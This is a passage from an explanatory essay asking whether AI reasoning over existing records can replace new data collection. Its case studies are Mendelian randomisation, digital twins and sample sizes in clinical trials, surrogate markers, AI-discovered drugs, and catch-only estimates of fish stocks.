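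AI may also find confounders in existing records. A doctor's notes may mention that a patient could barely walk to the consulting room, which no insurance code captures, and a language model can read millions of such notes. Hernán and Robins foresaw this use in 2016. A model would still miss any impression that the doctor acted on but never wrote down.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked whether AI scientists could avoid experiments altogether by testing their ideas on health records. They recommend using records to discard weak hypotheses, but think experiments are still necessary because records alone establish only correlations. They accept that records can show more than correlation if further assumptions are made. Emulating a trial requires one such assumption, that the analyst has adjusted for every important confounder.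 The close matches between emulations and trials in RCT-DUPLICATE suggest that this is nearly true for some drugs.

### Inherited variants as a natural experiment

For some questions, genetic inheritance has already assigned people to groups at random, much as a clinical trial would. Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes one of them on to a child at random. A variant that changes someone's cholesterol is therefore mostly unrelated to their diet, income or choice of doctor, and later illness cannot alter it. Epidemiologists compare people with and without such a variant, a method called Mendelian randomisation.

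The gene PCSK9 makes a protein that reduces the liver's ability to remove LDL cholesterol from the blood. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and their colleagues reported on Americans whom researchers had followed for 15 years. About 3% of the white participants had a variant that weakened the protein. Their LDL was 15% lower than other people's, and they had 47% less coronary heart disease. Later, larger studies put the reduction in heart disease closer to 30%. Companies developed drugs that block the protein, and in 2017 a trial with 27,564 patients found that one such drug, evolocumab, reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by 15%.

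The gene predicted the direction of the drug's effect but not its size. Evolocumab lowered LDL by 59%, about four times as much as the variant, yet prevented a smaller share of events. The people with the variant had had low cholesterol all their lives, while the patients in the trial took the drug for about two years. To estimate the effect of cholesterol itself, researchers divide the variant's effect on the disease by its effect on cholesterol:

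effect of cholesterol on disease = (effect of variant on disease) / (effect of variant on cholesterol).

Suppose a genetic variant lowers LDL cholesterol by 0.4 millimoles per litre and the log odds of heart disease by 0.2. Lowering LDL by 1 millimole per litre then lowers the log odds by 0.5, which cuts the odds by 39%. This is the effect of having lower LDL for life, so a short trial will usually find a smaller one.

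The same method gave early evidence that raising HDL, often called good cholesterol, might not prevent heart attacks. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks, and several companies spent heavily on drugs to raise it. In May 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues published a study of a variant in the gene LIPG that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats. If HDL protected the heart as strongly as the observational studies suggested, people with the variant should have had 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as everyone else. That same month Roche halted a trial of its HDL-raising drug dalcetrapib because it was not helping. Eli Lilly still went on to enrol about 12,000 patients in a trial of another such drug, evacetrapib, and stopped it in 2015 because the drug had more than doubled HDL without preventing heart attacks.

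Mendelian randomisation depends on three assumptions of its own. The variant must change the factor under study. It must not be more common in a population that has more of the disease for other reasons, such as diet, so researchers usually compare people of similar ancestry. And it must not affect the disease by any other route. Many variants that raise HDL also lower triglycerides, another blood fat, which is why the LIPG variant was so useful. Researchers can't fully verify this last assumption, but they can test it by comparing several genes. Variants that lower LDL through different mechanisms reduce heart disease by similar amounts for each unit of LDL, and it is unlikely that each has a hidden second effect of the same size.

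A genetic variant also cannot reveal the side effects of a particular drug. Torcetrapib, an earlier HDL-raising drug, increased deaths in a trial that Pfizer stopped in 2006. The extra deaths seem to have occurred partly because the drug raised blood pressure in a way unrelated to HDL. Many treatments, including most operations, have no genetic equivalent.

### Predicting a disease and changing it

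AI models can also learn from health records to predict who will fall ill. The best known is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. It works like a language model, but instead of the next word it predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come. It covers more than 1,000 diseases. The researchers trained it on the medical histories of 402,799 people in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study.

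About 76% of the time, Delphi-2M gives a higher risk to a person who is about to receive a diagnosis than to someone of the same sex and similar age who isn't. For diagnoses ten years ahead, the figure is 70%. It predicted heart disease about as well as the risk scores that doctors already use. For diabetes, however, a single blood test of long-term sugar levels predicted better than the model's sophisticated analysis of a person's whole recorded medical history.

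A model can predict well from associations that don't show how to treat patients. Delphi-2M predicts blood poisoning at eight times the usual rate in people who have any other hospital record. Part of the reason is that UK Biobank lacks hospital records for some participants, and hospitals make most diagnoses of blood poisoning, so the model has partly learned whose records are complete. That improves its predictions within UK Biobank but doesn't show how to prevent infection. Similarly, a model trained on prescription records might learn that people on blood-pressure drugs have more strokes, because doctors prescribe those drugs to people at high risk. Its predictions would be accurate, but taking patients off the drugs would cause more strokes.

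Shmatko and colleagues caution against reading the model's associations as causes that doctors could act on. To estimate what a treatment does, a researcher needs to know what would have happened to the same people without it, and predicting more accurately what did happen does not provide that information. In a randomised trial, random assignment provides a comparison group, and accurate predictions can reduce the number of patients needed.

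## Clinical trials with fewer patients and shorter follow-up

The number of patients a randomised trial needs depends mostly on how much the treatment helps, compared with how much patients' outcomes vary anyway. For a trial with two equal groups, or arms, and an outcome measured on a scale, the number of patients needed in each arm is

n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ².

Here δ is the difference the treatment makes to the average outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. The z terms reflect the acceptable error rates. By convention, a useless drug should have at most a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference (z_α = 1.96), and the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of size δ, should be at least 80% (z_β = 0.84).

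With these values, n is about 15.7 divided by the square of the standardised effect, δ/σ. A trial needs about 392 patients per arm if the drug's standardised effect is 0.2, 63 if it is 0.5, and 16 if it is 1.

Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so an AI that invented much better drugs would also make trials faster. The sample-size formula supports his argument, since doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab slows decline by about a fifth of a standard deviation over 18 months, and its maker, Eisai, enrolled 1,795 patients in the trial that showed this. By contrast, doctors in Ohio gave a gene therapy to 15 infants with a severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. At 20 months all 15 were alive and did not need a permanent ventilator,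 compared with 8% of untreated infants in an earlier study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the therapy in 2019 after trials with only 36 children.

### How often drugs work that well

Few drugs have effects that large. In 2012 Stefan Leucht and colleagues collected 94 meta-analyses of widely used drugs and found an average standardised effect of a little under 0.5. These drugs had already succeeded, so the average for new candidates is lower. The same year, Tiago Pereira, Ralph Horwitz and John Ioannidis searched about 85,000 comparisons in medical reviews for very large effects, defined as at least a fivefold change in the odds of an outcome. In about one comparison in ten, the first trial reported such an effect, but these trials were mostly small, and later trials nearly always found a smaller effect. The researchers found only one treatment with solid evidence of a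 very large reduction in deaths, a heart-lung machine for newborns who cannot breathe.

Such surveys miss some of the best treatments. Nobody ran a randomised trial of insulin for children dying of diabetes, because the benefit was obvious. The surveys also describe drugs found with past methods, so they can't show what a much better designer could achieve. But they suggest that Amodei's argument depends on new drugs working much better than most past ones.

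Researchers can also increase the average effect by selecting patients who are likely to respond. Suppose a drug has a standardised effect of 0.6 in a third of patients and none in the rest. The average effect is 0.2, so a trial in all patients needs 392 per arm. If a test could identify the third who respond, a trial in them alone would need 44 per arm. The researchers would have to test about 264 people to find these 88, still far fewer than the 784 needed for a trial in all patients.

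*Forecasting individual progression trajectories in Alzheimer's disease* describes simulated trials that used a model to enrol only people likely to decline quickly. A drug that slows decline by a quarter makes a bigger absolute difference to these people, so the trials needed 38 to 50% fewer patients. But a trial of fast decliners gives little evidence about everyone else.

### Digital twins

Researchers can reduce the unexplained variation in outcomes without changing the kinds of patients they enroll, by predicting part of that variation. They can do this with digital twins, which in this field are a model's predictions of how particular patients would fare on a placebo, based on measurements taken before treatment. Adjusting for these predictions multiplies the required sample size by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. With a correlation of 0.7,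 a trial designed to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would need 200 patients per arm instead of 392.

Actual correlations are much lower. In *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology*, Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins on a completed trial of 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Some of the researchers worked for AbbVie, the drug company, and others for Unlearn.AI, which sells the predictions. The correlation was 0.36 for CDR-SB, a rating of thinking and daily functioning, and 0.305 for ADAS-Cog 14, a set of mental tests. These correlations would cut the 392 patients to 341 and 356, respectively. The researchers estimated the overall saving at 5 to 10%.

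Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, used the same results to plan a larger trial. They work for Unlearn.AI and Parexel, a company that runs trials, so they too have an interest in the method. At 18 months the predictions had reduced the variance by 15.9% for CDR-SB but only 4.5% for ADAS-Cog 14. The researchers proposed enrolling 900 patients instead of 1,000. However, the planned trial has to succeed on both measures, and with 900 patients its power on ADAS-Cog 14 would fall from 90% to about 88%. This loss is small, but the harder-to-predict measure limits how far enrollment can be reduced.

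Most of the benefit may be achievable without AI. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, reanalysed 50 trials with 29,094 participants. Adjusting for facts recorded at the start, such as age and the first measurement of the outcome, reduced the variance by a median of 13.3% for outcomes on a scale and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. Machine learning gave no more precision than simple regression. These methods learned only from the patients in each trial, while digital twins also learn from earlier patients, so the study doesn't fully test digital twins. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* reports that an independent team matched the savings of digital twins with a much simpler method, which predicts a patient's outcome from the most similar past patients.

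If simple and complex models predict patients' outcomes equally well, the measurements taken at the start of the trial probably contain little information about those outcomes that the simple models don't already use. Adding a new measurement at the start, such as a blood test that tracks the disease closely, might raise the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes more than a better model would.

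A major advantage of digital twins is that a bad model does not bias the trial's result. Because the model is fixed before random assignment, useless predictions do not favour the drug, and they leave the estimate about as precise as it would be without them. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* extends this result to trials that measure the time until an event such as death. Using earlier patients only to build the predictions does not raise the rate of false positives, however different those patients were from the ones in the trial.

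The European Medicines Agency accepted this reasoning in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022). The agency judged PROCOVA, Unlearn.AI's procedure for using digital twins, acceptable for the main analysis of mid-stage and late-stage trials whose outcome is measured on a continuous scale. Companies could "in principle" enrol fewer patients, provided they plan for predictions that turn out worse than expected and still have enough patients for the trial's other purposes. The agency did not endorse any particular prediction model or say how accurate such models are.

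European regulators have since received few applications of this kind. EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, published minutes of a meeting with them in May 2026. Some regulators doubted that better predictions justify smaller trials, since trials also need patients for studying side effects and subgroups. They also disliked scores that nobody can interpret. The industry's statisticians replied that a score used only to make estimates more precise need not be interpretable, and that companies might otherwise shrink their trials by excluding more kinds of patients, which would be worse for science.

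### Borrowing control patients

A more radical way to enroll fewer patients is to replace some of the placebo group with patients from earlier trials. Unlike using digital twins, this can bias the result.

Suppose a company needs 392 patients per arm, but recruits only 196 for the control arm and takes the other 196 from an old trial. Ordinary care has improved since then, so the borrowed patients did 0.1 standard deviations worse than today's patients would. This lowers the control arm's average by 0.05 standard deviations and makes any drug look better by that amount. The chance that a useless drug appears beneficial rises from 2.5% to about 10%. If all 392 control patients come from the old trial, it rises to about 29%. As with health records, adding more patients of the same kinds would raise the chance further.

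In 1982 Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith compared studies of six treatments. Of the 56 that used past patients as controls, 44 favoured the treatment, compared with 10 of the 50 randomised trials. This was mainly because the past patients had done worse than the randomised controls. The infants with spinal muscular atrophy are an exception. Hardly any untreated infants survived, and no plausible difference between the groups could account for the survival of all 15 treated infants. Past patients work best as controls when the effect is very large, but a randomised trial could also be small in that case.

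Bayesian methods let researchers borrow in a more controlled way, by treating the earlier results as prior knowledge. In January 2026 the FDA set out its approach in a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. Companies may borrow if they explain in advance why the old data are relevant and how much influence the data will have, for example by giving the data's effective sample size. If the FDA agrees, a company can judge success by the probability that the drug works, given all the evidence, instead of keeping to the usual 2.5% limit on false positives. The FDA expects the methods to be most valuable for children and for rare diseases, where there are too few patients for an ordinary trial.

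The draft recommends giving data from earlier patients less weight than data from new ones whenever the relevance of the earlier data is uncertain. If a trial in children gave adult results full weight, the adult data alone might meet the test for success, regardless of how the children fared. Companies can fix the discount beforehand or use a rule that gives the earlier data less weight when the two sets of results disagree. Such a rule gives some protection, but a small trial may not reveal the disagreement.

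The FDA also points out that borrowing the difference between the treatment and placebo arms of an old randomised trial is safer than borrowing its placebo patients alone. If ordinary care has changed since then, it will often have affected both arms, so the difference between them stays roughly the same. The makers of Rebyota, a treatment for recurring *C. difficile* infections of the gut, borrowed this way by combining their final trial with an earlier randomised trial of the same product, and the FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. European regulators told EFSPI that they are neither for nor against Bayesian methods, but find such applications difficult to handle and still worry about false positives.

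### Rare harms

Even when a drug works so well that a trial with 16 patients per arm can show it, doctors still need to know whether the drug is safe. If each patient has probability p of suffering a harm, the chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. A trial in which nobody suffers the harm therefore rules out only rates above about 3/n.

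| Standardised effect | Patients on the drug | Harms ruled out if nobody has one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | more common than 1 in 131 |
| 0.5 | 63 | more common than 1 in 21 |
| 1.0 | 16 | more common than 1 in 6 |

The more effective a drug is, the fewer patients a trial needs to show that it works, but a smaller trial is less likely to reveal rare harms. Ruling out a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine against a diarrhoeal infection, withdrew it because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly 1 infant in 10,000. About 10,000 infants had received the vaccine in trials before its approval, too few to establish the risk. The makers of the next two vaccines against the infection each enrolled more than 60,000 infants.

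The rule of 3/n underestimates how many patients are needed to detect harms that also occur without the drug. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack each year and a drug raises this to 1.2%. Doctors can't tell which heart attacks the drug caused, so they have to compare the rates in patients who took the drug and patients who didn't. A one-year trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group.

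Prior knowledge can reduce the number of patients a trial needs. The tenth drug in a well-known class is less likely to have a surprising side effect than the first, and a model trained on thousands of failed molecules might identify a toxic one before anyone takes it. Regulators also accept some uncertainty at approval and look for rare harms afterwards in health records, where methods such as target trial emulation can help. But those records come from patients who have already taken the drug, so this approach still requires observations and only changes when they are made and who bears the risk. For a drug with a truly new mechanism, reasoning alone cannot establish with confidence whether it harms 1 in 10,000 patients.

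### Waiting for slow outcomes

Shorter follow-up usually means more patients. When the outcome is an event such as a heart attack, the trial's precision depends on the number of events, and the formula becomes

events needed = 4(z_α + z_β)²/(ln HR)²,

where HR is the hazard ratio. A drug that cuts the rate of events by a fifth (HR = 0.8) needs about 630 of them. If 5% of untreated patients have an event each year, the company can follow 3,500 patients for about four years or 14,000 for one year. The shorter trial would miss any benefit or harm that takes longer than a year to appear.

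To make trials shorter and enrol fewer patients, researchers look for a surrogate, an early marker they can measure in place of the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes, and tumour shrinkage is a surrogate for longer survival. AI might excel at finding markers, because the task involves searching large records for something that changes early and predicts what happens later. But a marker that predicts an outcome well can still be a poor surrogate, because a treatment may change the marker without changing the outcome.

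The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing they would save lives. The US government funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to check. Its organisers first gave the drugs to each patient and then randomised only those whose extra beats had decreased, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who was randomised.

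The organisers stopped giving the two drugs in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the harmless-looking extra beats but could also cause fatal rhythms in damaged hearts. Researchers could not have discovered the second effect from data on the first, however much they collected. HDL cholesterol was similarly a poor surrogate for heart attacks, even though it predicted them well.

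To show that a surrogate marker is trustworthy, researchers need several trials that measured both the marker and the final outcome. If the treatments that improved the marker most also improved the outcome most, a later trial can rely on the marker. In the 1990s, trials of HIV drugs showed that lowering the amount of virus in the blood prevented AIDS and death, so companies could test later drugs in months. Those first trials still had to follow patients long enough to record deaths. Even an established marker may not predict the outcome for a drug that works by a new mechanism.

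Regulators sometimes accept surrogates without this evidence. In 2015 Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad examined 36 cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012 that had relied on a surrogate. After several years, trials had shown that the drug lengthened life in 5 cases and had failed to show it in 18. For the other 13, nobody had reported whether it did. Patients got those drugs sooner, but the approvals did not give doctors the justified confidence that a longer trial would have, so they were not examples of substitution.

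### Testing better candidates

Companies could also need fewer trial patients if they tested fewer drugs that fail. According to FDA figures quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, which tests safety in small groups. About 33% of those pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25 to 30% of those pass phase 3, the large final trials. At these rates, about 15 drugs must enter phase 1 for one to get through phase 3. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would halve that number, a far bigger reduction than digital twins offer.

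Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, studied what determines these success rates. They begin by noting that the cost of developing each new drug, after inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists can now make about 800 times as many molecules a year as in the early 1980s and DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster.

Their explanation centres on predictive validity, the correlation between candidate molecules' scores in a laboratory model, such as a dish of cells or a sick mouse, and how well they work in people. Suppose a company tests many candidates and develops the one with the highest score. If scores and quality in people are both normally distributed, the chosen molecule's expected quality is its expected score multiplied by the correlation. The top score rises very slowly as the company tests more molecules.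 The table gives the chosen molecule's expected quality in people, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Correlation with results in people | 1,000 tested | 10,000 tested | 100,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

A company that tests 1,000 molecules with a correlation of 0.5 does better than one that tests 10,000 with a correlation of 0.4. In a fuller model where only a few candidates would ever succeed, Scannell and Bosley found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates a company can test.

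They also suggest why the correlation may have fallen over time. A laboratory model that predicts human results well soon leads to good drugs, and researchers then move on to other diseases, so the diseases that remain are those with poor models. This is a hypothesis, because companies rarely measure the correlation. To do so, they would have to test many drugs in people, including ones that scored badly in the laboratory model.

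Better reasoning could raise predictive validity without new trials, and human genetics suggests it already has. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Much of that evidence comes from re-examining existing data, as with PCSK9. But experts still misjudge drugs at the last stage. Novartis's chief executive expected its muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran to earn $5 billion a year at its peak, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success of human studies*. In 2026 the drug missed its goal in a late trial, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value.

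### Drugs discovered with AI

Trials of drugs that companies found or designed with AI give an early indication of whether AI picks better candidates. *Redefining drug discovery* recounts that 21 of 24 such molecules had passed phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with 40 to 65% of drugs in the past. Only about 40% succeeded in phase 2, which is close to the historical rate. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Success in phase 1 depends mostly on whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which AI seems to predict better than earlier methods did. Success in phase 2 depends on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients.

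Both figures are uncertain. The phase 2 rate comes from ten molecules, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The phase 1 result may reflect easy targets more than good design. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

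The most advanced drug with both an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scarring slowly destroys the lungs. In a phase 2 trial, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or rentosertib on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. Each group had only about 18 patients, so chance could account for much of the difference, and lung capacity is a surrogate for survival. Insilico has begun a phase 3 trial.

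Other candidates have failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion Pharmaceuticals' REC-994, which showed little benefit, and a cancer drug that Exscientia abandoned after a competitor's similar drug disappointed. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug as of October 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA should rule on in early 2027. But its discoverers at Nimbus Therapeutics used physical simulation as well as machine learning, and other companies had already shown that blocking its target, an enzyme called TYK2, helps patients.

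### Are trials the main obstacle?

Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about medical research and its regulation, argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that AI companies misjudge what holds medicine back. In her view, the main obstacles are clinical trials and regulation, which faster laboratory research will not remove. Trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Like Scannell and Bosley, she points to the rising cost of drugs during decades of scientific progress, and concludes that more scientific capability does not by itself produce more medicine.

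Her other examples concern treatments that already work. Adaptimmune brought two therapies for rare cancers to market but is still struggling to survive because developing them cost so much. In 2025, doctors treated an infant known as baby KJ with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. Scientists know how to do the same for other children, but high manufacturing costs, partly due to regulation, make this difficult. Applying more intelligence to the diseases would not directly solve either problem.

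The Covid-19 pandemic supports her view that organisation matters. In March 2020 British researchers started RECOVERY, a simple trial that ran in ordinary hospitals across the country. By June they had shown, in 6,425 patients, that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9%. The sample-size formula requires many patients to detect an effect that small, yet the trial took only three months. Amodei uses the Covid vaccines as his example of how quickly a very effective product can progress. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was very effective, with 8 cases of illness among the vaccinated and 162 in the placebo group. But the companies still enrolled about 43,000 people, because few would catch the virus in any given month and regulators wanted evidence of safety.

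The best reply to Teslo is that the rising cost of drugs is weak evidence about intelligence. The tools that improved so much mainly let companies make and test more molecules. Scannell and Bosley calculate that this matters far less than predicting which molecules will work in people. An AI that could make such predictions would spare companies most of their failed trials, which account for most of the cost. Teslo herself notes that the decline in productivity has eased in the past decade, partly because genetics has made these predictions more accurate.

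She would answer that trials produce the human data any such AI must learn from, so cheaper and faster trials would improve the predictions as well as test them. That seems right for diseases whose laboratory models are poor, since nobody can find out how poor they are without testing drugs in people. It also means that changing the rules for trials would make greater intelligence more useful, so the two sides disagree less about what to do than Teslo's title suggests.

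Phase 2 results will show whether AI can predict which drugs work. If the success rate of AI-discovered drugs rose from 40% to 60%, about 47 completed phase 2 trials would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. By 2023 companies had 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials, mostly in the first two phases, so a first answer could come within a few years. That answer would be most informative for drugs with new targets, but there are fewer of them.

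## Fish stocks: estimating what was never counted

Fisheries scientists can't count the fish in a sea, and most of the world's fisheries have no regular survey, only a record of how much the boats caught. About half of the world's marine catch comes from stocks (separate populations of fish) without a formal estimate of their size, according to *Improving Estimates of the State of Global Fisheries Depends on Better Data* (Ovando, Hilborn and colleagues, 2021). Many researchers have tried to work out from catch records alone how many fish remain. If they succeeded, better reasoning would substitute for survey data. Researchers can test these estimates on fisheries that have both catch records and full assessments, by comparing the estimate made from catches alone with the assessment.

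### Two stocks behind one set of catches

The simplest models describe a stock by its biomass, the total weight of the fish:

B(t+1) = B(t) + rB(t)(1 − B(t)/K) − C(t).

B(t) is the biomass at the start of year t and C(t) is the catch during that year. K is the carrying capacity, the biomass at which an unfished stock stops growing. The growth rate r is the fraction by which a very small stock would grow in a year. The middle term is the year's natural growth, which is zero when the stock is at K and small when few fish are left to breed. It peaks at rK/4, when the stock is at half of K. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the most that boats can take every year without shrinking the stock.

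Suppose boats start fishing an untouched stock and catch 20,000 tonnes in the first year, then 40,000, 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000 over the next four years. The stock could be large and slow-growing (K = 1 million tonnes, r = 0.1) or small and fast-growing (K = 150,000 tonnes, r = 0.5). The table gives the catch and the biomass at the start of each year, in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | Catch | Large, slow stock | Small, fast stock |
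|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 150 |
| 2 | 40 | 980 | 130 |
| 3 | 60 | 942 | 99 |
| 4 | 40 | 887 | 56 |
| 5 | 20 | 857 | 33 |
| 6 | | 850 | 26 |

The large stock is still at 85% of its unfished size, while the small one is down to 17%. If boats keep catching 20,000 tonnes a year, the large stock can sustain that catch indefinitely, but the small one will run out in the third year.

The catch fell after year 3 for a different reason in each stock. Boats took 6.4% of the large stock in year 3 and 2.3% in year 5, so they must have fished less. They took about 61% of the small stock in both years, so they fished just as hard but there were fewer fish. The catch depends on the biomass, the fishing effort, and the share of the stock that each unit of effort removes. As Ovando and colleagues put it, someone who knows only the catch has "one equation and three unknowns". Scientists therefore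 can't determine the stock's condition from catches alone. Climate sensitivity is hard to estimate for a similar reason, because several unknowns combined to produce a single history.

Catches do rule out any stock too small to have supplied them, which here means any K below about 136,000 tonnes if r is 0.5. They also narrow down the sustainable yield more than the stock's condition. The two stocks have fairly close maximum sustainable yields, 25,000 and 18,750 tonnes, but one has five times as large a share of its fish left as the other. A survey would easily distinguish them, even without counting every fish. If a ship towed the same net through the same places each year, its catch per tow would fall by 15% in one case and 83% in the other.

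### How assumptions fill the gap

CMSY, one of the most widely used catch-only methods, runs the production model through the recorded catches with many combinations of r and K, and discards those in which the fish run out. Both stocks in the example would pass this test, so the method also needs prior assumptions about how fast the species grows and how depleted the stock is now, even though depletion is what the user wants to find out.

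Leaving the second assumption vague can still bias the method. Suppose r is 0.5 and the program draws K evenly from all values up to 1 million tonnes. More than 90% of the values of K that the program keeps imply a stock at over half of its unfished size, because only a narrow range of K gives a stock that is badly depleted but has not run out. Ovando and colleagues warn that users can easily make a strong assumption about a stock's condition this way without noticing.

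The 2013 version of the method instead used a rule based on the catches. If the latest catch was no more than half of the largest, the program assumed that the stock was between 1% and 40% of its unfished size. In the example the latest catch is a third of the largest, so the program would keep the small stock and reject the large one. That would be right if the catch had fallen because the boats were running out of fish, but not if it had fallen because the government had cut their quotas.

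Ovando and colleagues show that such assumptions, when wrong, can make healthy stocks look overfished. They examined 26 stocks, most of them above the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield. CMSY and a second catch-only method classified nearly all of them as overfished. Some of the stocks had plenty of fish even though catches were far below their historical peak.

The same problem has distorted global estimates. Studies that counted a stock as collapsed when its catch fell below 10% of its peak concluded that 24 to 36% of fisheries had collapsed. Studies that used full assessments put the figure at 8 to 14%, according to Free, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *Blood from a stone*. They point out that catches also fall because of fuel prices, civil wars and new regulations. If managers use a catch-only method to limit fishing, later catches will reflect the limit, and the method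 will become less accurate.

The basic production model also assumes that r and K stay constant. *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* rearranges the production equation to calculate each year's growth as B(t+1) − B(t) + C(t), using biomass from full assessments. It finds that growth often drops suddenly before a collapse. Catch data alone would not reveal such a drop until boats could no longer find enough fish.

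### Testing the methods

Free and colleagues tested 11 catch-only methods on 135 real stocks with full assessments and on 5,491 simulated stocks whose true condition they knew exactly. The simulated stocks varied in type of fish and fishing history. The researchers measured how far each method's estimate was from the correct ratio of a stock's biomass to the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

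The median errors of the catch-only methods ranged from 32% to 60%. In similar simulations, models that also used the ages and lengths of fish had errors of 9 to 16% with the best data and up to 33% with poorer data. Most catch-only methods also did poorly at the simpler task of sorting stocks into underfished, fully fished and overfished.

The best case for the modellers is the superensemble, a machine-learning model that combines the estimates of four catch-only methods with two measures of how the catches fluctuate. It was trained on simulated stocks to learn which estimates are reliable in which circumstances. Its median error of 32% was about the same as that of the age-based models with the poorest data, but it did best on the same collection of simulated stocks it was trained on. On real stocks it was still among the best methods, though it tended to underestimate lightly fished ones.

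Other machine-learning methods are trained directly on real stocks with full assessments. One uses 56 statistics that describe the shape of the catch record. Another uses the answers to 12 questions, such as the fish's price and how deliberately boats pursue it. The second was by far the best at sorting real stocks into categories, but again it had been trained on the database used to test it.

Such a method has to extrapolate to the unassessed stocks that need it. Assessed stocks tend to belong to larger, slower-growing, more valuable species and to be in better condition than the rest. A link between price and condition that holds for Alaskan cod may not hold for reef fish in Indonesia, and nobody can check this without assessing the reef fish. Free and colleagues suggest a partial test on American stocks that have good data but are seldom assessed, since these resemble the unassessed ones.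 They recommend using catch-only methods as a temporary measure while managers collect data on the sizes or ages of fish.

Researchers still use these methods. *Assessing the sustainability of reef and demersal fish stocks in Northwest México* applies CMSY but warns that the results depend on the assumed growth rate and final condition of the stock. It uses them partly to identify which fisheries need closer study. This is sensible because a rough estimate can help decide where to survey, even if it can't replace the survey.

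### Better models or better data

Ovando and colleagues asked whether other existing records could make up for the lack of surveys. They tried to reproduce the assessed condition of 393 stocks with more than 25 years of catch data. Besides the catches, they used regional scores for the quality of fisheries management, the area of seabed trawled, and reconstructions of fishing effort. For comparison, they also ran their model with an abundance index from the full assessment, and made random guesses.

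| Information used | Median error | Stocks in the right category |
|---|---|---|
| Catches alone (CMSY) | 60% | 41% |
| Catches and management scores | 47% | 42% |
| Catches and trawled area | 50% | 38% |
| Catches and fishing effort | 63% | 48% |
| Catches and an abundance index | 29% | 69% |
| Random guess | 54% | 34% |

With any of the regional records but no abundance index, their model placed an average of 43% of stocks in the correct category, compared with about a third for random guessing among the three categories. CMSY had a larger median error than guessing did, partly because most assessed stocks are in fairly good condition and the guesses were centred on that condition.

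The abundance index made much more difference than any of the regional records. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of data, because the index came from the same assessments that supplied the correct answers, and a real survey would be noisier. Even with excellent data, an error of 29% remained because the model was simple. For example, the production model tracks the fish that boats can catch, while many full assessments track only those old enough to breed.

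Ovando and colleagues accept that someone might invent a far better catch-based model. But it would have to rely on strong assumptions, new data, or a pattern linking catches to abundance that also holds in unassessed fisheries. A very capable AI might find some of what it needs in old quota decisions, boat registers and fuel prices, which could often help it tell why a catch had fallen. The regional effort records were a crude attempt at this, and they may have helped so little because a single figure for a whole region describes few of its stocks well. Where nobody recorded how much boats fished, though, the AI may find nothing useful.

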